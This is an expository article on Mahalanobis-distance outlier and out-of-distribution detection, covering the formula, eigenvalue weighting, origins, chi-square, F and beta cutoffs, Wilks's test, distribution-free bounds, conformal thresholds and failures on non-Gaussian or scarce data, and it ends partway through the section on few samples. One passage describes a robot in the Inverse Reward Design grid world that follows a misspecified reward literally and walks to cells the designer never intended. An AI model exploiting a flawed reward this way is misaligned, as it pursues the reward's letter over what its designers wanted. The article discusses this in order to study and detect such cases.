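# Mahalanobis distance detectors and covariance estimation with few samples

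## What the Mahalanobis distance measures

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of a dataset, relative to the data's spread. Because it takes correlation into account, it can flag an unusual combination of values even when each value is ordinary on its own. Statisticians use it to find outliers, compare groups and assign cases to classes. Machine-learning researchers use it to find inputs that do not resemble a model's training data. It is named after the Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s.

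Suppose two features, such as readings from two thermometers in the same room, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. When one thermometer reads high, the other nearly always does too, so the point (2, -2) is much more unusual than (2, 2). A range check that allows each feature three standard deviations either side of its mean passes both points, but the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is about 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, -2).

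### The formula

The calculation needs a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean μ is the list of the features' average values. The covariance matrix Σ holds each feature's variance (its average squared deviation from its mean) on the diagonal. Off the diagonal it holds the covariance of each pair of features, which is the average product of their deviations and is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. For features of variance 1 the covariance equals the correlation, so Σ in the example has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). For a point x with p features,

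D² = (x - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x - μ)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is the precision matrix. The distance itself is the square root, D. With a single feature the formula shrinks to (x - μ)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

In the example the determinant of Σ is 1 - 0.81 = 0.19, and multiplying out gives

D² = (x₁² - 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

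For (2, 2) this is (4 - 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2. For (2, -2) the middle term changes sign, and the result is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 15.2/0.19 = 80. The average of D² over the distribution that supplies μ and Σ equals the number of features, whatever the distribution's shape, so the average here is 2.

### Marginal and joint novelty

The 80 is also the sum of two parts, one from each value. The first value contributes 2² = 4. Given a first value of 2, the best linear guess at the second is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the variance remaining around that guess is 1 - 0.81 = 0.19. The second value contributes its squared error from that guess divided by the remaining variance, or (-2 - 1.8)²/0.19 = 76. Nearly all of the 80 therefore comes from the mismatch between the two values rather than the size of either. For (2, 2), the error is only 0.2, and the second value contributes about 0.2.

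A point has marginal novelty when one of its values falls outside the range previously seen for that feature. It has joint novelty when every value is familiar but the combination is new. The point (3.2, 2.88) has marginal novelty because its first value exceeds the limit of three standard deviations. Its second value is exactly what the correlation predicts from the first.

| Point | Range check at ±3 | Squared Euclidean distance | D² |
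|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | passes | 8 | 4.2 |
| (3.2, 2.88) | fails | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| (2, -2) | passes | 8 | 80 |

The range check rejects the milder of the two oddities and lets the stranger one through.

Ecologists have measured how often this happens with real data. They use climate records from one region to model where a species can live, then apply the model to other regions. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warned that new combinations of values tend to go unnoticed when each value is within its sampled range. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, built a tool on the Mahalanobis distance to distinguish these combinations from values outside the range of a single variable, and tried it on an Australian shrub, *Acacia cyclops*. Of 10,785 points worldwide that lay within the reference range of every climate variable, 6,617 (61%) had new combinations of values,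 which checking each variable separately would have missed.

### Ellipses, whitening and eigenvectors

The points at a given D² form an ellipse around the mean (an ellipsoid, with more features) that is longest in the direction where the data spread most. In the thermometer example, the ellipse through (2, 2) is so thin that it also passes through (0.46, -0.46). By this measure, a disagreement of less than one degree between the thermometers is as unusual as both reading two degrees high.

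For normally distributed data, these ellipses are also the contours of equal probability density. SAS's *What is Mahalanobis distance* (2012) illustrates this with a simulated cloud of points that is wider than it is tall. The point (4, 0) is twice as far from the centre as (0, 2) in ordinary distance. But (4, 0) lies on the ellipse that encloses about 75% of the distribution, and (0, 2) lies on the one that encloses 90%, so (4, 0) has the smaller Mahalanobis distance and is less of an outlier. The choice of a cutoff on D² relies on this link with probability and shares its weaknesses.

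The distance is also ordinary Euclidean distance after a change of coordinates. Whitening is a linear transformation that leaves the data uncorrelated, with variance 1 in every direction, and so turns the ellipses into circles. SAS derives the formula by this route. Take the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix, a lower triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ, and set z = L⁻¹(x - μ). The squared length of z is then

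zᵀz = (x - μ)ᵀ (LLᵀ)⁻¹ (x - μ) = (x - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x - μ) = D²

For (2, -2) the whitened point is (2, -8.72). Its squared coordinates are 4 and 76, the same two parts as before.

Eigenvectors give the most useful account of what the distance rewards and penalises. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. For a covariance matrix the eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. If c₁ to c_p are the coordinates of x - μ along the eigenvectors, and λ₁ to λ_p the eigenvalues, then

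D² = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … + c_p²/λ_p

The covariance matrix of the thermometer readings has one eigenvector along the diagonal where the thermometers agree, with eigenvalue 1.9, and another along the diagonal where they disagree, with eigenvalue 0.1. The point (2, 2) lies on the first diagonal and (2, -2) on the second, each with squared coordinate 8. Dividing 8 by the matching eigenvalue gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, -2).

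Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue also whitens the data. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) applies this method to the internal activations of language models, and *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) applies it to image features. The whitened coordinates differ from the Cholesky ones by a rotation or reflection, which does not change lengths. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows more generally that projecting x - μ onto any p linearly independent vectors, such as suitably scaled eigenvectors, and adding up the squares yields the Mahalanobis distance for some covariance matrix.

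### Why low-variance directions weigh most

Each term in the sum has a variance in its denominator, so a deviation in a direction where the data barely vary adds far more to the sum than an equal deviation where they vary a lot. For the thermometers, it adds 19 times as much. The distance can therefore detect joint novelty, because a strong correlation between features creates a direction of small variance, and a point that breaks the correlation deviates in that direction.

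The heavy weight on low-variance directions helps if those directions distinguish anomalous inputs from normal ones. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that they did in the features of a neural network classifier. A handful of directions explained almost all the variance, and the rest did not contribute to classification. Anomalous inputs still varied more than normal inputs along the remaining directions, so a detector could use them. *ReMaD* (2026) warns that the distance magnifies noise if a low-variance feature is irrelevant. It therefore drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and, in one setting, keeps enough of the others to explain 99% of the variance.

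In the thermometer example, the diagonal of agreement carries 95% of the total variance (1.9 out of 2). A rule that kept 90% would discard the other diagonal and give (2, -2) a distance of 0, while a 99% rule would keep both. Variance alone can't determine which directions are noise, because a direction may vary little in the training data either because nothing there matters or because the data follow a regularity that new data may break. Small eigenvalues also cause numerical problems. A small sample estimates the smallest eigenvalues worst, and Σ has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero, which is why *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) discards directions with eigenvalues below about 10⁻⁷ before whitening.

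### What happens when the units change

Replacing x with Ax + b, where A is any invertible matrix, changes the mean to Aμ + b and the covariance to AΣAᵀ. Each A in the formula then cancels with its inverse, so D² stays the same. D² is therefore unaffected by a switch from metres to centimetres, or to new features that are linear mixes of the old ones, as long as A is invertible. As SAS points out, this invariance holds only if the covariance is transformed along with the data.

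Euclidean distance, by contrast, depends on the units. If the first feature goes from metres to centimetres, (2, -2) becomes (200, -2) and the second feature contributes almost nothing to the total. A common fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which removes the dependence on units but ignores correlation. It gives (2, 2) and (2, -2) the same squared distance of 8. The result also depends on which features the analyst recorded. If the analyst had stored the sum and difference of the two readings, which have variances 3.8 and 0.2, the point (2, -2) would become (0, 4) and its standardised squared distance would rise from 8 to 16/0.2 = 80. Because the sum and difference are uncorrelated, this matches the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is 80 for either pair of features.

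### Origin

The data that Mahalanobis himself describes came from living people, although many accounts trace the distance to a comparison of skulls. Nelson Annandale, a zoologist at the Indian Museum, had given him body measurements of 200 Anglo-Indians, nearly all men, from 1916 to 1919. Mahalanobis wanted to compare this group with Indian castes and tribes and with groups of European origin, a standard comparison in the racial anthropology of the time.

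Mahalanobis began with the Coefficient of Racial Likeness, a statistic devised by the English biometrician Karl Pearson. Mahalanobis (1931), in *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, explains that he gave it up because, although it adequately tested whether two samples differed, its value depended too much on the sample sizes to measure how much they differed. He dropped the size factor and called the result D². Modern statistics still uses separate quantities for the test and the distance. McLachlan (1999), in *Mahalanobis Distance*, notes that Hotelling's T², the usual test for a difference between two group means, is D² multiplied by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The multiplier is 25 for two groups of 50 and 250 for two groups of 500, but D² estimates the same gap in both cases.

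Later writers usually cite Mahalanobis (1936), *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, for the general definition. The distance originally measured how far apart two groups were. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Mahalanobis distance* describes it as a distance between the means of two normal distributions with a common covariance matrix. An outlier test replaces one of the means with a single observation.

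The third part of the study, *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (1940), reports the correlations between seven measurements, because the generalised distance requires them. The strongest correlation among the adults, 0.63, was between the length of the nose and the length of the upper face, of which the nose forms a large part. By the paper's means and standard deviations, a nose of about 57 mm is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and an upper face of about 58 mm is 1.5 standard deviations below it. Neither length is remarkable alone, but the combination has a D² of 12.3, compared with 2.8 when both lengths are 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

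### Unfamiliar combinations and misleading rewards

Joint novelty is more harmful in the design of artificial agents. An agent chooses actions to maximise a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the designer can check this function only in the situations they think of. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer had clear weather in mind.

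*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem in a small grid world, where a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. In one version the robot has two sensors, and some cells in the test map register as grass on one and as the target on the other. The designer's reward relies on only one sensor, which made no difference while the two agreed. A robot that takes the reward literally walks to the ambiguous cells. Each sensor's reading is familiar from training, so a range check would not flag these cells, but a distance that includes the covariance of the two readings can. If the sensors had agreed in every training cell, their correlation would be 1, one eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would be 0 and the distance could not be computed, which is a real difficulty for on-or-off features like these.

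In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own approach, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It considers several candidate rewards and avoids places where they disagree. In the example, it heads for the target on which both sensors agree. A Mahalanobis detector does less. It can mark a cell as unlike the training data, but it provides no information about what the reward there should be, and someone still has to decide whether the robot should stop, ask or take a detour.

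### Scoring a detector

Machine-learning researchers call the general task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and OOD otherwise. A detector gives every input a score, here D², and rejects inputs that score above a cutoff. Two measures of success are common in the literature, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both among the usual ones for images.

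AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random in-distribution input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, treats in-distribution inputs as the positives. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its cutoff accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023) gives both definitions and counts ties as half in the AUROC.

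Suppose a detector assigns twenty in-distribution inputs the D² values 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and assigns five OOD inputs the values 12.5, 18.5, 25, 40 and 80. Of the 100 possible pairs of an OOD input and an in-distribution input, the OOD input has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 90, so the AUROC is 0.90. A cutoff at 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution inputs, which is 95%. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those at 12.5 and 18.5, so the FPR95 is 40%.

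Another detector might give the same in-distribution scores but score the OOD inputs at 10.5, 25, 30, 40 and 80. The OOD input has the higher score in 10 + 80 = 90 pairs, so the AUROC is again 0.90, but the detector accepts only one of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 20%. AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs, while FPR95 uses a single cutoff, close to one a cautious user might choose. Both also depend on which OOD inputs the tester picked. A high AUROC on far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble the training data, is a poor guide to performance on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data closely.

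## Thresholds and the Gaussian assumption

A detector needs a cutoff on D² before it receives its first OOD input. The usual way to choose one is to assume that the in-distribution data are Gaussian, meaning jointly normal in all p dimensions.

If the in-distribution data are Gaussian, their mean and covariance describe them completely. A larger D² then always means a lower probability density, and every cutoff has a known false-alarm rate (the share of in-distribution points that the detector flags). One of these properties can fail while another holds. With heavy-tailed data, for example, D² may still rank points correctly by density even though the false-alarm rate calculated from the Gaussian assumption is wrong. Choosing the cutoff from held-out data corrects the false-alarm rate for data of any shape, but it can't correct a bad ranking.

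### The chi-square cutoff

The density of a Gaussian distribution at a point x is

f(x) = (2π)^(-p/2) |Σ|^(-1/2) exp(-D²/2)

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The point enters the formula only through D², and the density falls as D² rises.

The false-alarm rate comes from whitening. The whitened coordinates of a Gaussian point are p independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and D² is the sum of their squares. Such a sum follows the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p and variance 2p. With two features the tail has a simple form:

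P(D² ≥ t) = exp(-t/2)

Setting this probability to 0.01 gives a cutoff of -2 ln(0.01) = 9.21. For the thermometers, about 12% of Gaussian readings would lie at least as far out as (2, 2), and about 4 in 10¹⁸ would lie at least as far out as (2, -2).

### Cutoffs for an estimated mean and covariance

The chi-square distribution of D² assumes that μ and Σ are known. A real detector estimates them with the sample mean and the sample covariance S, and the distribution of D² then depends on whether the tested point was among the n points used for the estimates.

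For a new point, the error in the sample mean raises the variance of the difference by a factor of 1 + 1/n, and the errors in S fatten the tail. The comparison is a Hotelling test between a group of one and a group of n, with T² = D² × n/(n + 1). It leads to

D² ~ [p(n-1)(n+1) / (n(n-p))] F(p, n-p)

where ~ means "has the distribution of" and F(p, n-p) is the F distribution, the ratio of two independent chi-square variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. With p = 2 and n = 20 the multiplier is 2 × 19 × 21/(20 × 18) = 2.217. The value that F(2, 18) exceeds 1% of the time is 6.01, so the cutoff is about 13.3.

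A point that took part in the fit has pulled the mean towards itself and stretched S in its own direction, so its distance comes out smaller. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the law for this case alongside the chi-square one:

D² ~ [(n-1)²/n] Beta(p/2, (n-p-1)/2)

The beta distribution lies between 0 and 1, so the D² of a fitted point cannot exceed (n-1)²/n, which is 18.05 for 20 points. For example, suppose nineteen readings of a single feature are 0 and the twentieth is a. The mean is a/20 and the sample variance is a²/20, so the twentieth reading has D² = (19a/20)² / (a²/20) = 18.05, however large a is.

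The table compares the three laws for two features and, where there is a fit, 20 points.

| Tested point | Law of D² | Average D² | 1% cutoff | Chance of exceeding 9.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any point, true μ and Σ | chi-square | 2 | 9.21 | 1% |
| New point, fitted mean and S | scaled F | 2.49 | 13.3 | 3.3% |
| Point used in the fit | scaled beta | 1.90 | 7.55 | 0.23% |

The chi-square cutoff will miss outliers when it is used to clean a small dataset, and it will raise more than three times the expected number of false alarms when it is then used to screen new data.

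Statisticians have confused these cases in print. *Appropriate critical values when testing for a single multivariate outlier* (1996) shows that an earlier recommendation, p(n-1)/(n-p) times an F(p, n-p) value, is wrong for finding an outlier among the fitted points. Its example is a clinical dataset with 10 patients and five variables, where D² cannot exceed 81/10 = 8.1. At the 1% level, the chi-square cutoff is 15.1 and the earlier formula gives about 99, so no patient could exceed either cutoff. The correct formula gives about 7.7 for testing one patient chosen in advance.

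An analyst can also refit the mean and covariance without the suspect point and test it as a new point. With 20 points, two features and a fit to the other 19, the 1% cutoff from the F distribution is about 13.6. This test gives the same decisions as comparing the ordinary distance with 7.55, because each distance determines the other. Quality control uses different names for the two situations. *Statistical Details for Individual Observations*, from the documentation for the statistics package JMP, calls a chart Phase I if its limits come from the plotted data and Phase II if they come from a historical dataset.

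The difference shrinks as n grows. For new points with two features, the 9.21 cutoff has a false-alarm rate of 1.3% with 100 fitted points and 1.03% with 1,000. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) gives the rule of thumb that the squared distances behave like chi-square variables once n and n - p both exceed 30. That may be adequate for the bulk of the distribution, but outlier tests use the tail. In *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009) examined 100 points in six dimensions, which easily satisfies the rule. For distances from a fit that leaves out the tested point, they found that the chi-square limits were systematically too low and that the F distribution was clearly better. At the 1% level, the cutoff for a new point in that setting is 16.8 by chi-square and about 19 by F.

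### Wilks's test and the number of points examined

All these cutoffs assume a single point picked without looking at the data. An analyst usually looks for the most extreme of n points, and the largest of many distances is large even when none of the points is an outlier. The standard solution goes back to Samuel Wilks, who in 1963 derived the exact distribution of a statistic for each single point and used it to build a conservative test for the most extreme point.

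Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011), in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, describe the method. Wilks compared the scatter of the data with and without each point. Write A for the matrix (n-1)S and A₍ᵢ₎ for the same matrix computed without point i. The determinant of such a matrix is proportional to the squared volume of the data's ellipsoid, so the ratio

Rᵢ = |A₍ᵢ₎| / |A| = 1 - nDᵢ²/(n-1)²

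measures how much the ellipsoid shrinks when the point is gone. The point with the smallest ratio is the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance, and the beta law for D² follows from the law of Rᵢ.

Wilks used a Bonferroni bound to allow for the search. The probability that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so testing each of the 20 points at 0.01/20 = 0.0005 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the dataset to at most 1%. With two features, the cutoff rises from 7.55 to 10.7, which means the test declares a point an outlier if removing it cuts the determinant to less than 41% of its value.

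The bound loses almost no accuracy when the analyst is looking for a single outlier. *Multivariate statistical outliers* (Caroni-Richardson, 1990) confirmed this by simulation for samples of up to 100 points and up to five dimensions, but found that the corresponding bound for two or more outliers was inaccurate. Several outliers can also distort the fit so much that none of them has a large distance, a problem that robust estimators address.

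Cutoffs in reference tables often include this correction without a note to that effect. The CBU statistics Wiki, a help site at a Cambridge research unit, quotes published values of about 11 for 30 cases and two variables, and 15 for 100 cases and fewer than three variables. These are close to the cutoffs from Wilks's test at the 5% level for two variables, 10.6 and 14.2, and well above the chi-square cutoff at the same level, 5.99.

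Riani and colleagues point out that, without the correction, if 1,000 clean observations each have a 1% chance of crossing a limit, about ten will cross it, and the probability that none does is roughly exp(-10), or 0.005%. Cerioli and colleagues give the example of anti-fraud services that monitor trade in the European Union. These services have hundreds of transactions to check in each of thousands of markets, so uncorrected tests would overwhelm investigators with false signals.

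For truly Gaussian data, the correction raises the cutoff only moderately. With 1,000 points, two features and known μ and Σ, the cutoff that gives a 1% chance of any false alarm is 23.0 instead of 9.21, so a point has to lie 4.8 standard deviations out to be flagged, instead of 3.0. A detector that screens a continuous stream of inputs has no fixed n to correct for, so its designer has to decide how many false alarms a day are tolerable and derive the rate per input from that. For example, a 1% rate on 10,000 inputs a day gives an average of 100 false alarms.

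### Heavy tails keep the ranking and break the cutoff

For a large family of non-Gaussian distributions, a larger Mahalanobis distance still means a lower density. These are the elliptical distributions, whose density depends on x only through D², provided that the density falls as D² rises.

The multivariate t distribution belongs to this family. To generate a point from it, take a Gaussian point and divide its deviation from the mean, in every coordinate, by the same random number. Occasionally this number is small, and the whole point lands far out. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often this happens, with smaller values giving heavier tails. For two features and ν above 2,

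P(D² ≥ t) = (1 + t/(ν-2))^(-ν/2)

With ν = 5, the cutoff of 9.21 flags 3.0% of in-distribution points instead of 1%, which a user might tolerate. The error grows quickly at higher cutoffs. A cutoff of 23.0 flags 1 in 220 points instead of the 1 in 100,000 expected under a Gaussian. In datasets of 1,000 clean points, this cutoff would raise at least one false alarm about 99% of the time instead of 1%. Corrections for multiple tests raise the cutoff into the part of the tail where the Gaussian assumption is least reliable.

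### A bound for any distribution

There is a guarantee that needs no assumption about shape. The average of D² is p whatever the distribution, and a quantity that is never negative can't often be far above its average. (If more than a tenth of people earned over ten times the average income, they alone would push the average above its stated value.) This gives

P(D² ≥ t) ≤ p/t

The bound appears in *A New Generalization of Chebyshev Inequality for Random Vectors* (2007). Navarro (2013) proves it in *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality* by whitening the data and adding up the variances, as above.

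For two features and a cutoff of 9.21, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 2/9.21, or 21.7%, whereas the rate for Gaussian data is 1%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would require a cutoff of 200. Navarro compares the bound with the Gaussian at a cutoff of 8, where the bound guarantees that at least 75% of the data lie inside the ellipse and a Gaussian has 98.2% inside. No tighter bound holds without further assumptions, because some distributions attain this one. If 78.3% of the data sit exactly at the mean and the other 21.7% are spread evenly around the ellipse D² = 9.21, the false-alarm rate at that cutoff is 21.7%.

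The bound also assumes that the true mean and covariance are known. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) remove that condition in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*. They whiten the n fitted points and the new point using the mean and covariance of all n + 1. The squared lengths of the whitened points then add up to p(n + 1), so only a limited number of them can be long. If the points are independent draws from one distribution, the new point is no more likely than any other to be among the long ones. With 20 fitted points and two features, at most 6 of the 21 points can be far enough out to correspond to a distance of 9.21, so the bound is 6/21, or 28.6%.

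However high the cutoff, the bound for 20 points and two features never falls below 2/21, or 9.5%, so this method can't guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate from so little data. That guarantee would take at least 199 points, and with 199 the cutoff would have to exceed 400. Stellato and colleagues expect their limits to be more conservative than those based on the F or chi-square laws. With 20 points, the Gaussian assumption gives a cutoff of 13.3, while this method gives no usable cutoff, which shows how much the assumption contributes when data are scarce.

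### Cutoffs from held-out data

If the designer has more data, measuring the false-alarm rate is better than bounding it. The designer splits the in-distribution data, fits the mean and covariance on one part, computes D² for the m points in the other part, and sets the cutoff from those m values. The split matters because the points used for fitting have smaller distances than new points. In the table above, the fitted points average 1.90 and the new points average 2.49.

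A conformal threshold is a version of this with an exact guarantee for finite m. It relies on exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the points doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new point is exchangeable with the held-out points, its D² is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values. So if the cutoff is the largest of 99 held-out distances, a new in-distribution point has at most a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it. For a general false-alarm rate α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest held-out distance, where k is (m + 1)(1 - α) rounded up.

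If k is larger than m, no finite cutoff provides the guarantee. With 20 held-out points, the lowest rate that can be guaranteed is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The guarantee holds on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the draw of the held-out points, so any particular cutoff may have a higher false-alarm rate. If D² varies continuously, a cutoff from 99 points has a 5% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 3%. With 999 points the true rate still averages 1%, but its standard deviation is only about 0.3 percentage points. The guarantee also applies only to in-distribution inputs as a whole, so a detector that flags 1% of them may flag 20% of those from one rare but legitimate source. If the in-distribution data drift after deployment, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

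A correct false-alarm rate does not mean that the detector finds anything, because a detector that ignored its input and assigned random scores would satisfy the same guarantee.

In *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024) used data from a manufacturer of tissue-paper machines, measured every second for about 19 hours. They plotted five randomly chosen variables from the 119 relevant ones and found them far from Gaussian, even though experts had judged the period free of anomalies. They therefore replaced the chi-square cutoff with two alternatives. One is the largest distance in the training data. The other is extrapolated from a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, fitted to the top 1% of training distances.

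Both replacements set the cutoff using the distances of the same points used to fit the detector, which biases it downwards. This bias is small when there are many readings per variable. Exchangeability is a bigger problem, because readings one second apart resemble each other, so hours of data may contain far fewer independent conditions than readings. Tonini and colleagues state the corresponding assumption, that the training data must represent the full operating variability of the process under normal conditions.

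### Shapes that the mean and covariance miss

The Gaussian assumption also makes the mean and covariance a complete description of the distribution, which no choice of cutoff can do. Many distributions have the same mean and covariance, and a given point has the same D² under all of them.

Mahalanobis distance can misrank points even when the distribution is elliptical, if the density doesn't fall steadily with distance from the mean. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius r are an example. Time of day has this shape when recorded as the sine and cosine of an angle. The mean is the centre of the circle and the variance in each direction is r²/2, so every data point has D² = 2. The centre has D² = 0, the most normal score possible, although no data lie there. A faulty clock that reported zero for both values would therefore go undetected. A point at twice the radius is also accepted,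 because its D² of 8 is below the cutoff of 9.21.

Two clusters with an empty middle cause the same problem. Suppose two equally common clusters have centres at (-5, 0) and (5, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions. The pooled data then have variance 26 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. The midpoint has D² = 0 even though it lies five standard deviations from each centre. A point at (10, 0), five standard deviations from the right-hand centre, has D² = 100/26 = 3.8 and passes, but a point at (5, 4), only four standard deviations from the same centre, has D² = 17 and fails. If the analyst knows which cluster each training point belongs to, using a separate mean for each cluster removes most of the problem. Class-conditional detectors work this way.

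Binary features, which are either on or off, also make the chi-square cutoff unreliable. A feature that is on in 1% of cases has variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. When it is on, it contributes 0.99²/0.0099 = 99 to D² if it is independent of the others. With ten such features, the cutoff at the 1% level is 23.2, so any point with even one feature on exceeds it, and the detector flags 9.6% of ordinary cases instead of the intended 1%.

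They can also make the ranking useless. Suppose two binary features are independent and equally often on and off, and a third is on exactly when the first two differ. Only four of the eight possible patterns ever occur. Each pair of features is uncorrelated, so S approaches a diagonal matrix with variances of 0.25, and D² approaches 3 for all eight patterns, including the four that never occur. The covariance matrix records only pairwise relations, and the rule here involves all three features at once. The Mahalanobis distance detects an unusual combination of values when it breaks a linear relation between features, but can miss one that breaks any other kind of rule.

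### Why the mean is untypical in high dimensions

In high dimensions, a one-sided cutoff that flags only large distances misses points unusually close to the mean, even if the data are exactly Gaussian. Many neural networks represent an input by 768 numbers. For Gaussian data with 768 features and known μ and Σ, D² has mean 768 and standard deviation √(2 × 768), or about 39. Nearly all the points therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, at a distance D of about 27.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

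The mean has D² = 0, which is almost 20 standard deviations below the average D². The density there is exp(384) times the density at a typical point, but the region near the mean is so small that data almost never fall in it. An input whose features all took their average values would therefore be extremely unusual, yet a detector that flags only large distances would give it the lowest possible anomaly score. If every feature of a typical input moved halfway to its average, D² would fall to about 192, and the detector would not flag that input either.

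A two-sided test catches both. For 768 dimensions it would accept D² values between about 671 and 873 and flag 1% of Gaussian points, half of them for being too close to the mean. This test depends more on the Gaussian assumption than the one-sided test does, because the shell is thin only if the squared deviations in different directions vary nearly independently. Under a multivariate t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, each feature alone looks close to normal, but a shared random divisor scales all the deviations together and raises the standard deviation of D² from 39 to about 446. Most ordinary points would fall outside the accepted range. The features of real networks also depart from normality, by amounts that differ between models.

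High dimension also makes a deviation in a single direction harder to detect. For 768 Gaussian features, the one-sided 1% cutoff on the squared distance is about 862, or 94 above the average. An otherwise typical input must deviate by nearly 10 standard deviations in one direction to have an even chance of exceeding the cutoff, compared with about 3 for two features.

### Checking whether the data are Gaussian

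A quantile-quantile (QQ) plot visually compares the observed values of D² with their assumed distribution. The analyst sorts the n values and plots the i-th smallest against the value predicted for that rank, usually the point below which a fraction (i - 0.5)/n of the distribution lies. If the assumption holds, the points follow the line where observed and predicted values are equal. Heavy tails and outliers bend the upper end of the plot upwards. The ring would give a flat line because all its distances are the same.

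The correct reference distribution for a Q-Q plot of squared distances depends on the sample size. With two features and 20 points, all used to fit the mean and covariance, the predicted value for the largest squared distance is 7.4 under the chi-square distribution and 6.4 under the beta distribution, which is the correct one for fitted points. An analyst who used chi-square would see the largest distances in Gaussian data fall below the line and might conclude that the tails were too light. For held-out points, the correct reference is the F distribution.

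*Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) turns this comparison into an algorithm. For a single cluster, it fits a Gaussian, measures how much the observed distances differ from the beta distribution, and removes the observation with the lowest density. The full method does this with several clusters, which suits data with an empty middle better than a single mean does.

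Mardia's kurtosis reduces the check to one number, the average of (D²)² over the sample, with the covariance computed by dividing by n instead of n - 1. For large Gaussian samples, its expected value is p(p + 2) and its standard deviation is about √(8p(p + 2)/n). With two features and 100 points, these are 8 and 0.8. The kurtosis of the ring is 4, because every D² is 2. For a large sample from a multivariate t distribution with two features and ten degrees of freedom, it is about 10.7.

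Schwager and Margolin (1982), in *Detection of Multivariate Normal Outliers*, considered Gaussian data in which some points may have a shifted mean. They showed that, under very general conditions, the locally best test for outliers rejects the hypothesis of no outliers when Mardia's kurtosis is large. "Locally best" means most powerful against slight shifts, among tests that respect the symmetries of the problem. Mardia's kurtosis therefore serves as a test for both outliers and normality, and a high value can't distinguish a few bad points in Gaussian data from clean data with heavy tails. The analyst has to look at the points themselves, because bad points should be removed, while heavy tails call for a higher cutoff.

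Data can pass both the QQ plot and kurtosis checks without being Gaussian. Suppose each point's D² is drawn from the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the point is placed at distance D from the origin along one of the two coordinate axes, with the axis and direction chosen at random. The data form a cross. Their mean is 0, their covariance matrix is the identity, and their squared distances follow the chi-square distribution exactly, so the QQ plot is straight and the kurtosis is 8, as it is for Gaussian data in two dimensions. The 9.21 cutoff gives the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, but it doesn't flag the point (2, 2), which lies well away from both arms of the cross and has D² = 8.

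## What goes wrong when samples are few

A covariance matrix for p features has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 1,275 for 50 features and about 295,000 for 768. A detector has to estimate them all from n samples and then invert the matrix, which gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variance. If n is larger than p but comparable to it, the computed distances from new points to the mean are much too large. If n is no larger than p, the sample covariance S has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, can give a very unusual input a distance of zero.

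### The eigenvalues spread out

The sample covariance S is unbiased, so the sample variance along any direction fixed in advance is right on average. But the eigenvectors of S depend on the data. The first is the direction in which the sample varies most and the last is the direction in which it varies least, so the largest eigenvalue tends to be too large and the smallest too small.

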